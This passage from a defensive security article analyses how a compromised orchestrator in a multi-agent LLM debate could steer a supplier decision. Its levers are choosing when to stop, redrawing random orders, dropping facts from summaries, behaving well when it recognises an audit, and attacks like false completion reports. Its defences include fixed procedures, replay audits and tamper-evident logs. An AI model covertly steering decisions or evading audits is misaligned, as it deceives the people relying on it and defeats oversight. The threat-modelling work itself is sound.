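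Restarting the discussion has a similar effect. If one run succeeds half the time, at least one of three independent runs will succeed 88% of the time. An orchestrator could presumably use Magentic's memory reset this way, although nobody has tried it.

An orchestrator can steer the decision by choosing when to stop only if agents change their answers during the discussion. In Qian's debates they rarely did, and an orchestrator with similar agents could wait a long time for a majority to appear.

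### A leader who only decides when to stop

*Influence through Ignorance* (2007), by the economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, studies a very similar problem, in which a leader and a follower see the same evidence. The leader can't lie or hide anything, and only chooses, after each new piece of evidence, whether to collect another. It can still influence what the follower does by stopping when the evidence supports the action it wants and continuing when it doesn't.

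Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow give the persuader more freedom in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor can design any investigation but must report the result truthfully. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. With the best investigation for the prosecutor, the judge convicts every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones, or 60% of all defendants. That is 0.3/0.5, the same limit of p/q. If evidence arrives in small pieces and never runs out, a leader who can only choose when to stop can do almost as well.

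The judge gets this result despite knowing exactly what the prosecutor wants, which suggests that warning agents about the orchestrator may not protect them. An agent given a selective summary can allow for what may be missing. But when agents have seen all the evidence collected so far, they learn nothing more about the suppliers from the decision to stop, so they have nothing to correct for.

The debate model is more worrying than the economic ones in one respect, because its agents treat one another's answers as new facts. Their support for Birch can rise a long way without anyone learning anything about Birch, whereas the judge's opinion changes because the investigation produced new facts.

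### Debates that aren't neutral

A later paper, *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), examines when the martingale result stops applying. It contrasts that result with an earlier model by Hu and colleagues, in which one good initial answer makes the next round more likely to be correct. Yoa and colleagues propose a system in which a leader answers alone and consults other agents, one at a time, only while it is unsure. They prove that the symmetry condition generally fails for the leader when only the leader receives everyone's messages. An orchestrator that receives all the agents' messages and writes the final answer is in much the same position.

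Their leader stops the discussion when the probabilities it assigned to the words of its own answer are high enough. This saves a lot of computation, but it would be a poor safeguard against a biased leader, because one that was confident in Birch from the start wouldn't consult the other agents.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to make debate better than neutral. The first is to generate more initial answers than there are agents and start the debate from a varied selection. This can raise the chance of success at the start, but the rounds that follow are still neutral. The second is to train agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of one another's. Opinions then drift toward the right answer, provided that confident agents are right more often.

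A hostile orchestrator could misuse both methods. Selecting first answers that favour Birch would raise p before the debate began, and so raise the limit p/q. If Birch's supporters merely sounded more certain, the drift could favour Birch. Zhu and colleagues point out that language models often express high confidence when they are wrong.

Choi and colleagues tried a more drastic change. They used the answer key to lock each agent as soon as it gave the correct answer, and reused that answer in every later round. In five-round debates with Qwen, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. The researchers intended this only as an upper limit, since real systems don't have an answer key. An orchestrator that wants Birch doesn't need an answer key, because it can stop consulting each agent that says "Birch" and keep questioning the rest. Every answer in the log would be genuine, but only one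 side would have had the chance to reconsider. The experiment locked in only correct answers, so we can only guess how well this would work for wrong ones.

### Agreement as the signal to stop

Many debate systems stop as soon as the agents agree, even though agents can agree very quickly and be wrong. This rule seems to take the decision about when to stop away from the orchestrator.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. The models first answered separately and then had three rounds of discussion. They agreed on most questions. For those questions, stopping at agreement ended the process after an average of 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, depending on the subject, with the separate answers counted as round one.

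Accuracy on questions where discussion stopped before the last round ranged from 94.9% in mathematics to 67.9% in law. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 questions, and on 469 of those (23.9%) they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer. In law, this share was 34.8%.

Stopping early didn't necessarily cause these mistakes. The researchers counted the 469 cases after all the rounds had finished, so further discussion hadn't corrected them. Debating to the end and taking a majority vote also gave roughly the same range of accuracy, from 66.7% to 94.2%. The experiment does show that unanimity is weak evidence of a good decision, and that a system that acts on unanimity will usually do so after at most one round of discussion.

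An orchestrator could exploit a rule that ends the discussion once the agents agree, even if it can't change the rule. If the orchestrator produces a quick agreement by choosing the first speaker or leaving facts out of a summary, the discussion ends at once, before the influence of those choices has time to fade. The orchestrator can then truthfully say that it followed the procedure.

### Runs that end too soon or run out of time

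Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, examined 147 records of AI systems at work and found that in 56 of them (38.1%) the system stopped before completing its plan. These failures involved no attacker. In one run, after the first search failed, the agent declared that the answer was "diamond" and skipped the other five steps. The systems were researching questions or fixing code, and some consisted of a single agent, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a panel stops debating too soon. But early endings were common enough that one wouldn't look unusual in a log.

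The researchers then tested a deliberate version on a pipeline of ten agents by having the planner falsely report to the orchestrator that the task was complete. They counted the attack as a success if the system carried out less than half of its plan. It succeeded in 81% to 86% of runs, depending on the model the agents used (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5), and the system recovered from fewer than 10% of successful attacks. The paper calls a different attack the most effective one, although it reports a lower success rate for it (61% to 72%). Because another agent deceived an honest orchestrator, the experiment shows that stopping is easy to trigger, but not what a hostile orchestrator could gain from it.

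Letting the rounds run out can be as useful to an orchestrator as stopping early. In Kaesberg's system, a tied vote leads to another round of discussion and another vote. If the panel hasn't decided after the maximum number of rounds, the system adopts the first agent's answer.

How often this fallback applies depends on the voting method. When each agent had a single vote, more than 99% of discussions on one set of questions were settled at the first attempt. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, 59% reached the five-round limit, because the models approved too many answers and kept producing ties. An orchestrator that wants Birch could therefore choose approval voting, let an agent that prefers Birch speak first, and wait for the discussion to reach the limit. Kaesberg's consensus methods instead favor the last agent to speak, who writes the final answer once enough agents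 agree.

These are quirks of one research system, but every system needs a rule for discussions that end without a decision. Sending the question to a person is slower than adopting one agent's answer, but it gives the orchestrator less reason to create a deadlock.

### Rules fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is to set the number of rounds before the discussion begins and count only the vote taken after the last round. This prevents an orchestrator from waiting for a lucky vote or a temporary lead and then stopping the discussion.

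Stopping a discussion early probably reduces accuracy very little. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer about 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 school mathematics problems. A vote without debate was right on 94.4% of the general-knowledge questions and 99.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 93.8% and 99.0% after five rounds of debate. Kaesberg found that accuracy on another set of questions tended to fall when agents had to talk for longer before voting, although the results were noisy.

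Developers still have a good reason to want a flexible rule, because most debates don't need five rounds and each one costs money. Morandi's solution is a sequential test, a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for checking data as it arrives without the usual penalty for peeking. After every round, a judge model gives the agents' agreement a score from 0 to 1. The test adds up

log( f₁(score) / f₀(score) )

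where f₁ is how likely that score is if the agents have converged, and f₀ is how likely it is if they haven't. Researchers estimate both from earlier debates. For error rates of 5%, the discussion stops with a consensus when the total reaches 2.94 and without one when it falls to −2.94. Otherwise it continues, up to a limit of eight rounds. With the values in Morandi's worked example, a single score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the discussion immediately.

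The guarantee limits each of the two mistakes, stopping too soon and wrongly giving up, to at most 5% of the time, but it assumes that scores in different rounds are independent. They aren't, because agents repeat themselves. In simulations with strongly related scores, the error rates rose to about 7%, which seems tolerable.

A much bigger problem is a judge whose scores don't distinguish good agreement from bad. On the mathematics problems, the test stopped the debates after an average of 1.01 rounds, and 97.0% of the answers were right. On the general-knowledge questions, 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit. In the calibration debates, the judge's average score was 0.95 when the group's answer was wrong and 0.93 when it was right, so the scores were useless for deciding when to stop.

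The guarantee fails if a hostile orchestrator is also the judge, because one high score at the right moment is enough to break it. A separate judge helps, but the orchestrator may still choose what that judge reads. Morandi calls the judge a single point of failure and didn't test the method against an attacker.

Other rules check whether the answer is safe to act on. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues address the problem of agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages these probabilities. Using questions with known answers, they find a cut-off that the right answer clears at least 95% of the time. For a new question, the system keeps every option above the cut-off. It acts if only one option is left and passes the question to a person if there are several.

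This flagged 81.9% of the cases in which the agents agreed on a wrong answer, but also 31.9% of those in which they agreed on the right one. In law, it settled only 6.2% of the questions by itself. A simple threshold on the average probability caught nearly as many wrong agreements (79.4%) but came without a guarantee.

The 95% guarantee holds for any round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round in which only one option is left, because that brings back optional stopping. Much the same team deals with this gap in a second paper. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, let the user set a budget, which is the highest acceptable chance of acting on a wrong answer. After each round, the system:

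1. describes the debate by two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the next one;
2. finds the most similar earlier debates, at least 128 of them, and checks how often the leading answer was right;
3. subtracts a margin for chance and another for the differences between those debates and the new one;
4. acts if the result is high enough, and otherwise holds another round or, after the last, asks a person.

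With a budget of 22%, for example, the system reserves 5 points for errors in the method itself and acts once the estimate reaches 83%. On one set of school science questions, it acted in 75.5% of cases and was wrong in 2.3% of all cases, compared with 4.1% for stopping at agreement. On a harder set, it acted wrongly in 4.4% of cases, compared with 15.5% for stopping at agreement. Part of the improvement comes from acting less often, and a confidence threshold tuned so that the system acted equally often did about as well.

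This guarantee does cover stopping at any round, but it depends on more assumptions. The earlier debates must be similar enough to the new one, and the two numbers must capture nearly everything relevant. If either assumption might fail, the chance of that failure has to be added to the budget.

None of these assumptions is safe with an orchestrator that can alter the inputs. Both methods learn from past debates and require a new debate to come from the same process. An orchestrator could relay everything faithfully while the developers collect their data, then leave out one fact that counts against Birch in the supplier decision. The agents would report high probabilities for Birch, the debate would look like the reliable ones in the records, and the system would act on the agents' answer.

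The guarantees also hold only on average over many decisions. A system with a permitted error rate of 5% can stay within that limit even if an attacker steers one decision in every hundred, and that decision may be about the largest contract of the year. The methods also need past questions with known answers, and it isn't clear what the right answer would be for a panel that disagrees about whether price matters more than security.

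A fixed number of rounds needs no past data and has no scores for the orchestrator to influence, so it is more robust than the more sophisticated rules. It only removes the orchestrator's control over timing, but the orchestrator can still steer what happens within each round. Ordinary code has to enforce the number, refuse restarts and record the vote after every round. If the orchestrator sets the number after reading the agents' first answers, it can choose a short discussion when Birch starts ahead and a long one when Birch doesn't.

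## Detecting and containing a compromised orchestrator

Fixing the number of rounds prevents the orchestrator from choosing when discussion stops. Ranked ballots largely remove its control over voting order, and simultaneous first answers largely remove its control over turn order. But an orchestrator that loses one means of control can use another. If the supplier panel votes by ranked ballot after exactly two rounds, an orchestrator that wants Birch can still leave Alder's clean security record out of the digest. The few measures that limit several means of control at once are therefore especially useful.

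Nobody seems to have tested any such measure against an orchestrator that steers the group's decisions. The tested defences protect honest planners from planted text or from malicious agents. The arguments for the other measures come from arithmetic, statistics and experience with similar problems elsewhere.

### Fixing the procedure before the case is known

An orchestrator that sets the procedure case by case can choose from thousands of procedures. Five agents can speak in 120 different orders, three suppliers can be put to the vote in six orders, and the discussion might end after any of five rounds. That makes 3,600 combinations, not counting changes to the options, the questions or the summaries. If the orchestrator can predict how the agents will respond, it only needs to find one combination that leads them to choose Birch.

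A developer can remove most of this choice by writing the procedure down before there is a case to apply it to. For supplier decisions, the rules might be:

- Every bid that meets the deadline goes on the ballot, along with "keep the current system", and any agent can add an option.
- The questions have a standard wording.
- The agents answer separately, then discuss for two rounds and read one another's original messages.
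- Ordinary code counts ranked ballots under a named rule with a named tie-break.
- A run that fails or stalls goes to a person and doesn't simply start again.

The orchestrator regains its discretion if it can choose among several approved procedures after reading the bids. Vague exceptions have the same effect. A rule that extends the discussion "if important questions remain open" lets the orchestrator decide which questions are important. Allowing no exceptions is also risky, because a panel might learn of a serious security flaw in its last round and have no time to discuss it. A person could grant an extension in such cases and record the reason.

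A fixed procedure can still favour someone. If the suppliers always enter the amendment vote in alphabetical order, Cedar wins the cycle every time. A supplier that knows the rule might bid under a name starting with Z to enter last.

### Random draws that nobody can repeat

Drawing the order at random stops the orchestrator from choosing it, though the order still affects the outcome. In the example with five software tests, Birch won in one of the ten possible orders. An orchestrator that picks the order can get Birch every time, while one that has to accept a random draw gets Birch 10% of the time.

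All of this protection can disappear if the orchestrator is able to draw again. If each draw has a chance p of producing a useful order, the chance that at least one of k draws does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 10%, 22 draws give the orchestrator a 90% chance of getting at least one favorable order. In the supplier cycle, where p is one third, five draws give it an 87% chance. The orchestrator's final order did come from a random number generator, so a log that contains only the last draw looks normal.

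Redraws can also be disguised. The orchestrator might report a crash and restart the run, or make a trivial change to the list of options that triggers a new shuffle. If it knows the random number in advance, it can try different versions of the list until one of them shuffles well. A safe draw therefore needs a strict sequence:

1. Code freezes the lists of options and agents.
2. A component outside the orchestrator's control draws one random number.
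3. Code computes the order from that number and the frozen lists.
4. Code records the number, the order and any restart, and a restart reuses the same number.

The number could come from a public source, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's beacon, which publishes a new random value every minute. If the procedure specifies in advance which minute's value to use, anyone can recompute the order afterwards.

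### The same problem in distributed ledgers

Blockchain designers have dealt with a problem much like steering. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and usually one participant at a time decides which pending transactions go into the next block and in what order. That participant might see a large purchase about to push up a price, buy first, and sell afterwards. Every transaction is genuine, and the ledger records each one correctly. Philip Daian and colleagues documented the practice in 2019 and called the profit "miner extractable value".

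In 2020, Mahimna Kelkar and colleagues proposed order-fair consensus. Participants report the order in which they received transactions. If at least a fraction γ of them received A before B, the ledger must put A before B, so no single participant sets the order.

The reported orders can form a majority cycle, just as rankings can. If three computers report such a cycle among three transactions, no order satisfies the rule when γ is two thirds or less. Kelkar and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule so that A must come no later than B, which lets the ledger put all the transactions in a cycle into the same batch. The ledger still needs a way to order the transactions within the batch. Cycles can also overlap and keep growing, which delays the ledger, and researchers have since proposed designs to fix that.

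Only part of this carries over to a panel of agents, because supplier bids, unlike transactions, mostly have no arrival order worth respecting. But a panel can handle cycles the same way, by treating the options in the cycle as tied and breaking the tie in a way the orchestrator can't influence. In the supplier case, all three bids are in the cycle, so a person or a random draw would have to choose the winner.

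On some ledgers, users encrypt their transactions and reveal them only once the order is final. A panel can similarly fix the speaking order before any answers come in. This protects less well if the orchestrator sets the order itself, because it may be able to guess the agents' answers from their instructions.

### Running a decision again

If the orchestrator keeps some discretion, an auditor can measure how much it affected the outcome by replaying the decision with the options and speakers reordered and the stopping round changed.

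Some replays need almost no compute. If the agents submitted full rankings, code can recount the vote under every voting order. If the log contains a vote after every round, the auditor can see what the group would have decided if it had stopped earlier. To test a new speaking order or a fuller summary, the agents have to answer again. The orchestrator shouldn't run any of these replays, since it could steer them too.

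The auditor can test a random sample of 30 procedures instead of all 3,600. A two-round debate among five agents takes 15 responses, so 30 replays take 450. If Birch wins all 30, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would win under more than 90% of the procedures. If Birch wins 15, the share of procedures under which it would win is probably between 32% and 68%.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so some replays should use the original procedure. If Birch wins only half of those, a different winner under another procedure is weak evidence that the procedure changed the result. The replays have to restore whatever the orchestrator may have removed. If Alder was missing from the list every time, thirty wins for Birch are little evidence that the agents prefer it to Alder.

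A replay like this measures one decision. To find out whether a system generally depends on a lever, the auditor needs many cases. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a first-speaker advantage as large as the one Xu and colleagues found, 79.8% of contested cases against 58.8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. The number of contested cases needed for each order is

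n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.798, p₂ is 0.588 and p̄ is their average, 0.693. The top line comes to about 3.28 and the bottom one to 0.0441, so the auditor needs about 75 contested cases per order. Only about 45% of the questions in that experiment were contested, which means some 167 questions per order. With three agents and four rounds, that is roughly 4,000 responses in total.

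Running the same questions in both orders can reduce the number of cases needed, to as few as 35 contested cases if changing the order only ever moves results in one direction. Small effects take far more cases to detect, about 1,565 per order to tell 50% from 55%. An orchestrator that steers one decision in twenty can't change an average by more than five percentage points, so a test of averages will probably miss it. Important decisions are therefore worth replaying one by one.

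### Why a changed outcome doesn't prove intent

Even if the replays show that Birch would have lost under most other procedures, the orchestrator could be honest. It has to choose some voting order, and in a cycle every order decides the winner. Speaking order also had a large effect in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where nobody was cheating. Replay reveals only that the orchestrator had an opportunity to steer, which is a good reason to change the procedure but not to accuse anyone.

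A pattern across cases is better evidence. If the orchestrator chooses procedures without regard to who benefits, Birch should win about as often as it does under random procedures. Suppose Birch bids for 40 contracts and wins 30% of the replays for each one. It should then win about 12 contracts, and it would win 20 or more by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

Even then, the cause may be an innocent habit, such as always listing bids alphabetically. Unlike a habit, which stays the same from case to case, steering has to adapt. To favor Birch, an orchestrator puts it last when there is a cycle, stops early when Birch is ahead and lets the discussion run when Birch is behind. The auditor should therefore check whether the procedure changed with what the orchestrator had learned about the agents' views.

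The auditor could also give the orchestrator the same case twice, with the names Alder and Birch swapped throughout the second version. If the orchestrator's procedure favours the same name both times, even though that name is now attached to the other bid, it is hard to find an innocent explanation. But an orchestrator that recognises the test might behave well during it.

An auditor who looks for this kind of statistical evidence across twenty suppliers, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, should expect one false alarm. The auditor will also find no pattern if an orchestrator steers only one contract out of 40.

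### Splitting up the orchestrator's job

An orchestrator that plans, summarises, counts and acts can use its control of one stage to hide manipulation at another. A developer can give these jobs to different components. For example, a planner proposes the questions, code delivers the agents' messages, a separate model writes any summary, and code counts the ballots. If the agents are deciding on a purchase, the component that places the order holds the password for doing so and accepts a result only from the counting code.

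This prevents a simple override, because the planner can't send its own result to the component that acts. It doesn't prevent a dishonest shortlist, since the counting code will still count a vote between Birch and Cedar. But each component now has fewer ways to steer the decision, and the developer can also limit the information each one receives. A planner without access to the agents' first answers has to guess which rival to drop. A summariser without access to the rankings may be unable to tell which fact would change the security agent's choice.

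Separate components can still fail together if they run on the same model and share its preferences, or if they read the same document containing planted text. One component may also follow a message that falsely appears to come from another. In one attack Wang tested, planted text disguised as a configuration update from an "upstream orchestrator" gave the planner a new role. Components should therefore accept instructions only through a channel that verifies the sender.

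The orchestrator shouldn't be able to edit the log. The code that delivers the messages can write it, and include in each entry a short fingerprint of the previous one. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, so a copy of the latest fingerprint, stored elsewhere, will expose the edit. The log should contain what each agent received and wrote, rejected options, random draws, restarts and the vote after each round, though it can't contain an option that nobody raised.

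These measures make a system slower and more expensive. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 papers and finds that stronger protection consistently requires more time and computation. It also concludes that no single defence strategy does well on scalability, robustness, overhead and coverage together.

### Checking the plan

Wang proposes two checks on a plan. In the goal check, a model scores how well each step fits the user's goal, from 0 to 1, and the plan is flagged if the average is below 0.4. The other check uses a reference planner, a model from a different family that writes its own plan for the same goal without reading the planted text. This check flags the original plan if the two plans differ by more than 0.4, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.

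With GPT-5 as the planner, the goal check flagged 84% to 95% of attacked plans, depending on the attack, and the reference planner flagged 89% to 97%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the goal check flagged only 2% to 23%, while the reference planner flagged 80% to 100%. In 25 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the checks flagged 90% or more of the attacked plans. A filter for suspicious keywords flagged none.

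Wang reports these rates without giving a false-alarm rate for either check, and the reference planner probably raises many false alarms. It flagged every one of DeepSeek-R1's plans even though the attacks never changed them, evidently because the two models plan differently. Even without an attack, GPT-5's plans for the coding task averaged 0.45 on a similar measure of change, which is above the threshold. The ordinary critic also raises false alarms. When GPT-5 played the critic, it reported trouble in 52% of unattacked travel plans.

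Adding both checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.69 to 0.62 for Qwen-Plus and from 0.68 to 0.55 for GPT-5. The change for Qwen-Plus is about two runs out of 32. The rate counts only attacks the critic notices, so a lower rate doesn't clearly mean a safer system.

Wang concludes that a checker has to run on a different model from the planner. The results for GPT-4o fit this well, since GPT-4o caught at most 10% of the attacks when it criticised its own plans. But Llama-3.3-70B caught between 30% and 100% in the same test. A different model is still a sensible choice, though it requires an extra plan for every task.

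Neither check would be likely to catch a careful orchestrator. A plan to compare only Birch and Cedar fits the goal of choosing a supplier, so it passes the goal check. If dropping Alder changes one step out of five, the plan differs from the honest one by only 0.2, half the threshold. Lowering the threshold would produce even more false alarms. Comparing the two plans' lists of options and questions item by item might work better, because it would reveal a missing supplier, but nobody has tried this.

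### Protecting an honest orchestrator from its agents

Orchestrators often revise their plans when something goes wrong, and a malicious agent can exploit this by writing a misleading report. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks this attack. An agent that fails must pick a reason from a fixed list, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found", instead of writing its own explanation to the planner. The planner then repairs the plan with seven permitted operations, including rerunning a step, rewording its instruction, giving it to another agent and removing it. Each revised plan must pass checks on which tools each agent can use and who can receive its output.

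The researchers compared the system, also called Kaer, with Magentic-One and with ControlValve, an earlier defence that fixes rules for each task in advance. They used 14 tasks that can't be fully planned beforehand and 14 attacks by one malicious agent. Each combination of system and model had 820 attack runs and 70 normal runs.

| Model | System | Attacks blocked | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
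| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kaer | 79.9% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ControlValve | 78.7% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magentic-One | 50.1% | 84.3% |

The protection makes Kaer worse at normal tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 19 fewer of the 70 normal runs than the undefended system. Many of the lost tasks depended on something an agent had learned during the task, such as a file's location, which agents couldn't report using the fixed list of reasons. When agents could report failures in free text, Kaer completed 74.3% of normal tasks but blocked only 75.7% of attacks.

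In several of the attacks, a malicious agent influenced decisions that the orchestrator normally makes, such as when to stop and which agents to use. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a malicious agent got Magentic-One to end the task early with a wrong answer in 70% of attempts, and to leave out another agent in 54%. Neither attack ever worked on Kaer. ControlValve let a malicious agent exclude another in 80% of attempts, more than the undefended system did, because its rules check the instructions that the orchestrator sends and don't detect a missing step.

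Kaer was worse than Magentic-One at catching an agent that skipped its work and simply reported success. This attack succeeded against Kaer in 34% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol, and never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. The researchers then had a model check each successful output, which took an extra call per step. This raised the share of blocked attacks from 86.6% to 96.8% when the malicious agent always reported success.

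Mallick and colleagues assume that the orchestrator and planner are trustworthy, so their defence doesn't cover a compromised orchestrator. Some of the design's checks might still help contain one if separate code enforced them. For example, every step's output has to feed into a later step, so a plan that collects the legal agent's opinion but doesn't pass it on is invalid. The planner could get around this check by never asking the legal agent.

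The table shows what the two defences might do about each lever. For a hostile orchestrator, all of it is inference from their designs.

| Lever | Wang's two checks | Kaer |
|---|---|---|
| Options | May catch a plan that changes a lot, but not one missing bid | Doesn't check the list |
| Questions | Catch questions that serve a different goal | Keeps agents' text away from the planner, which can still word instructions as it likes |
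| Voting order | Could catch it only if the plan lists the votes | Doesn't check it |
| Turn order | Could catch it only if the plan lists the speakers | Makes it harder for an agent to exclude others, but the planner still sets the order |
| Summaries | Don't see them | Requires outputs to reach a later step, but doesn't check whether they are complete |
| Stopping time | Could catch it only if the plan specifies the rounds | Blocks agents' attempts to end a task early, but not the planner's |

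Agents might also learn to give a suspicious source less weight. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study this with a model of opinion formation from sociology. When an agent hears only from a central hub, its belief b after each round becomes

γs + (1 − γ)αb + (1 − γ)(1 − α)h

where s is the agent's initial belief, h is the hub's, γ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief and α is its resistance to changing its current one. Suppose the agent starts with no belief in Birch, the hub always insists on Birch, and α is 0.5. With γ at 0.3, the agent's belief in Birch settles at 54%. With γ at 0.6, it settles at 25%.

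Making every agent stubborn prevents useful agreement too, so Abedini and colleagues adjust trust during the discussion. They report that this limits the attacks while the agents continue to cooperate. But their attacker can't change who talks to whom or how the rounds work, and an orchestrator controls both. An orchestrator may also steer without ever stating an opinion, which leaves the agents no stubborn message to distrust. If all messages pass through it, an agent that stops trusting it is left mostly with its own view.

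### What security guidance covers

Organisations that follow published security guidance will get some protection against a compromised orchestrator, though not much of it concerns steering. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the non-profit's general catalogue of agent threats to systems with several agents. In December of that year, OWASP (2025) published a top ten of risks for agentic applications, developed with more than 100 experts. Several entries bear on orchestrators:

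- **Agent goal hijack.** In the words of Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, attackers manipulate "an agent's natural-language input" to change its goals.
- **Insecure communication between agents.** PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* lists instructions hidden in messages on their way to an agent, replayed old messages and attacks on routing.
- **Cascading failures.** The examples in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* include a planner whose unsafe steps an executor runs automatically, and an orchestrator that spreads a tainted software release to every connected agent.
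- **Rogue agents.** This entry, which also appears in the summary *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, comes closest to an orchestrator with a goal of its own.

A separate OWASP system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities includes "Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation" among its categories.

On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the 30-page document is the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically about agentic AI.

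Steering doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories defined above. Goal hijack explains how an orchestrator might end up with the goal of getting Birch chosen, but not how it achieves that goal. The messages in a steered run are genuine and arrive intact, so secure communication doesn't help. The orchestrator also stays within its permissions, because drawing up a shortlist is part of its job. The "rogue agents" entry describes such an orchestrator, but a security team would still have to realise that a shortlist can be an attack. Standard measures such as minimal permissions and protected logs help indirectly, by making an override harder and giving an auditor a record to replay.

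Research on agent security has similar gaps. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, argue that the guide leaves out several failures, including reasoning that breaks down between planners and executors. Shahriar and colleagues find that most defences target injection and that researchers have largely neglected communication between agents as a point of attack. Chu finds no published defence in seven of the survey's 28 categories. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests attacks that build up across sessions, so a defender has no standard way to measure protection against an orchestrator that nudges one contract a month.

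A team that uses one of these guides could add steering to its threat model without waiting for a new edition. For each of the six levers, the team would record which component makes the choice, when, and what information that component has about the agents' views by then.
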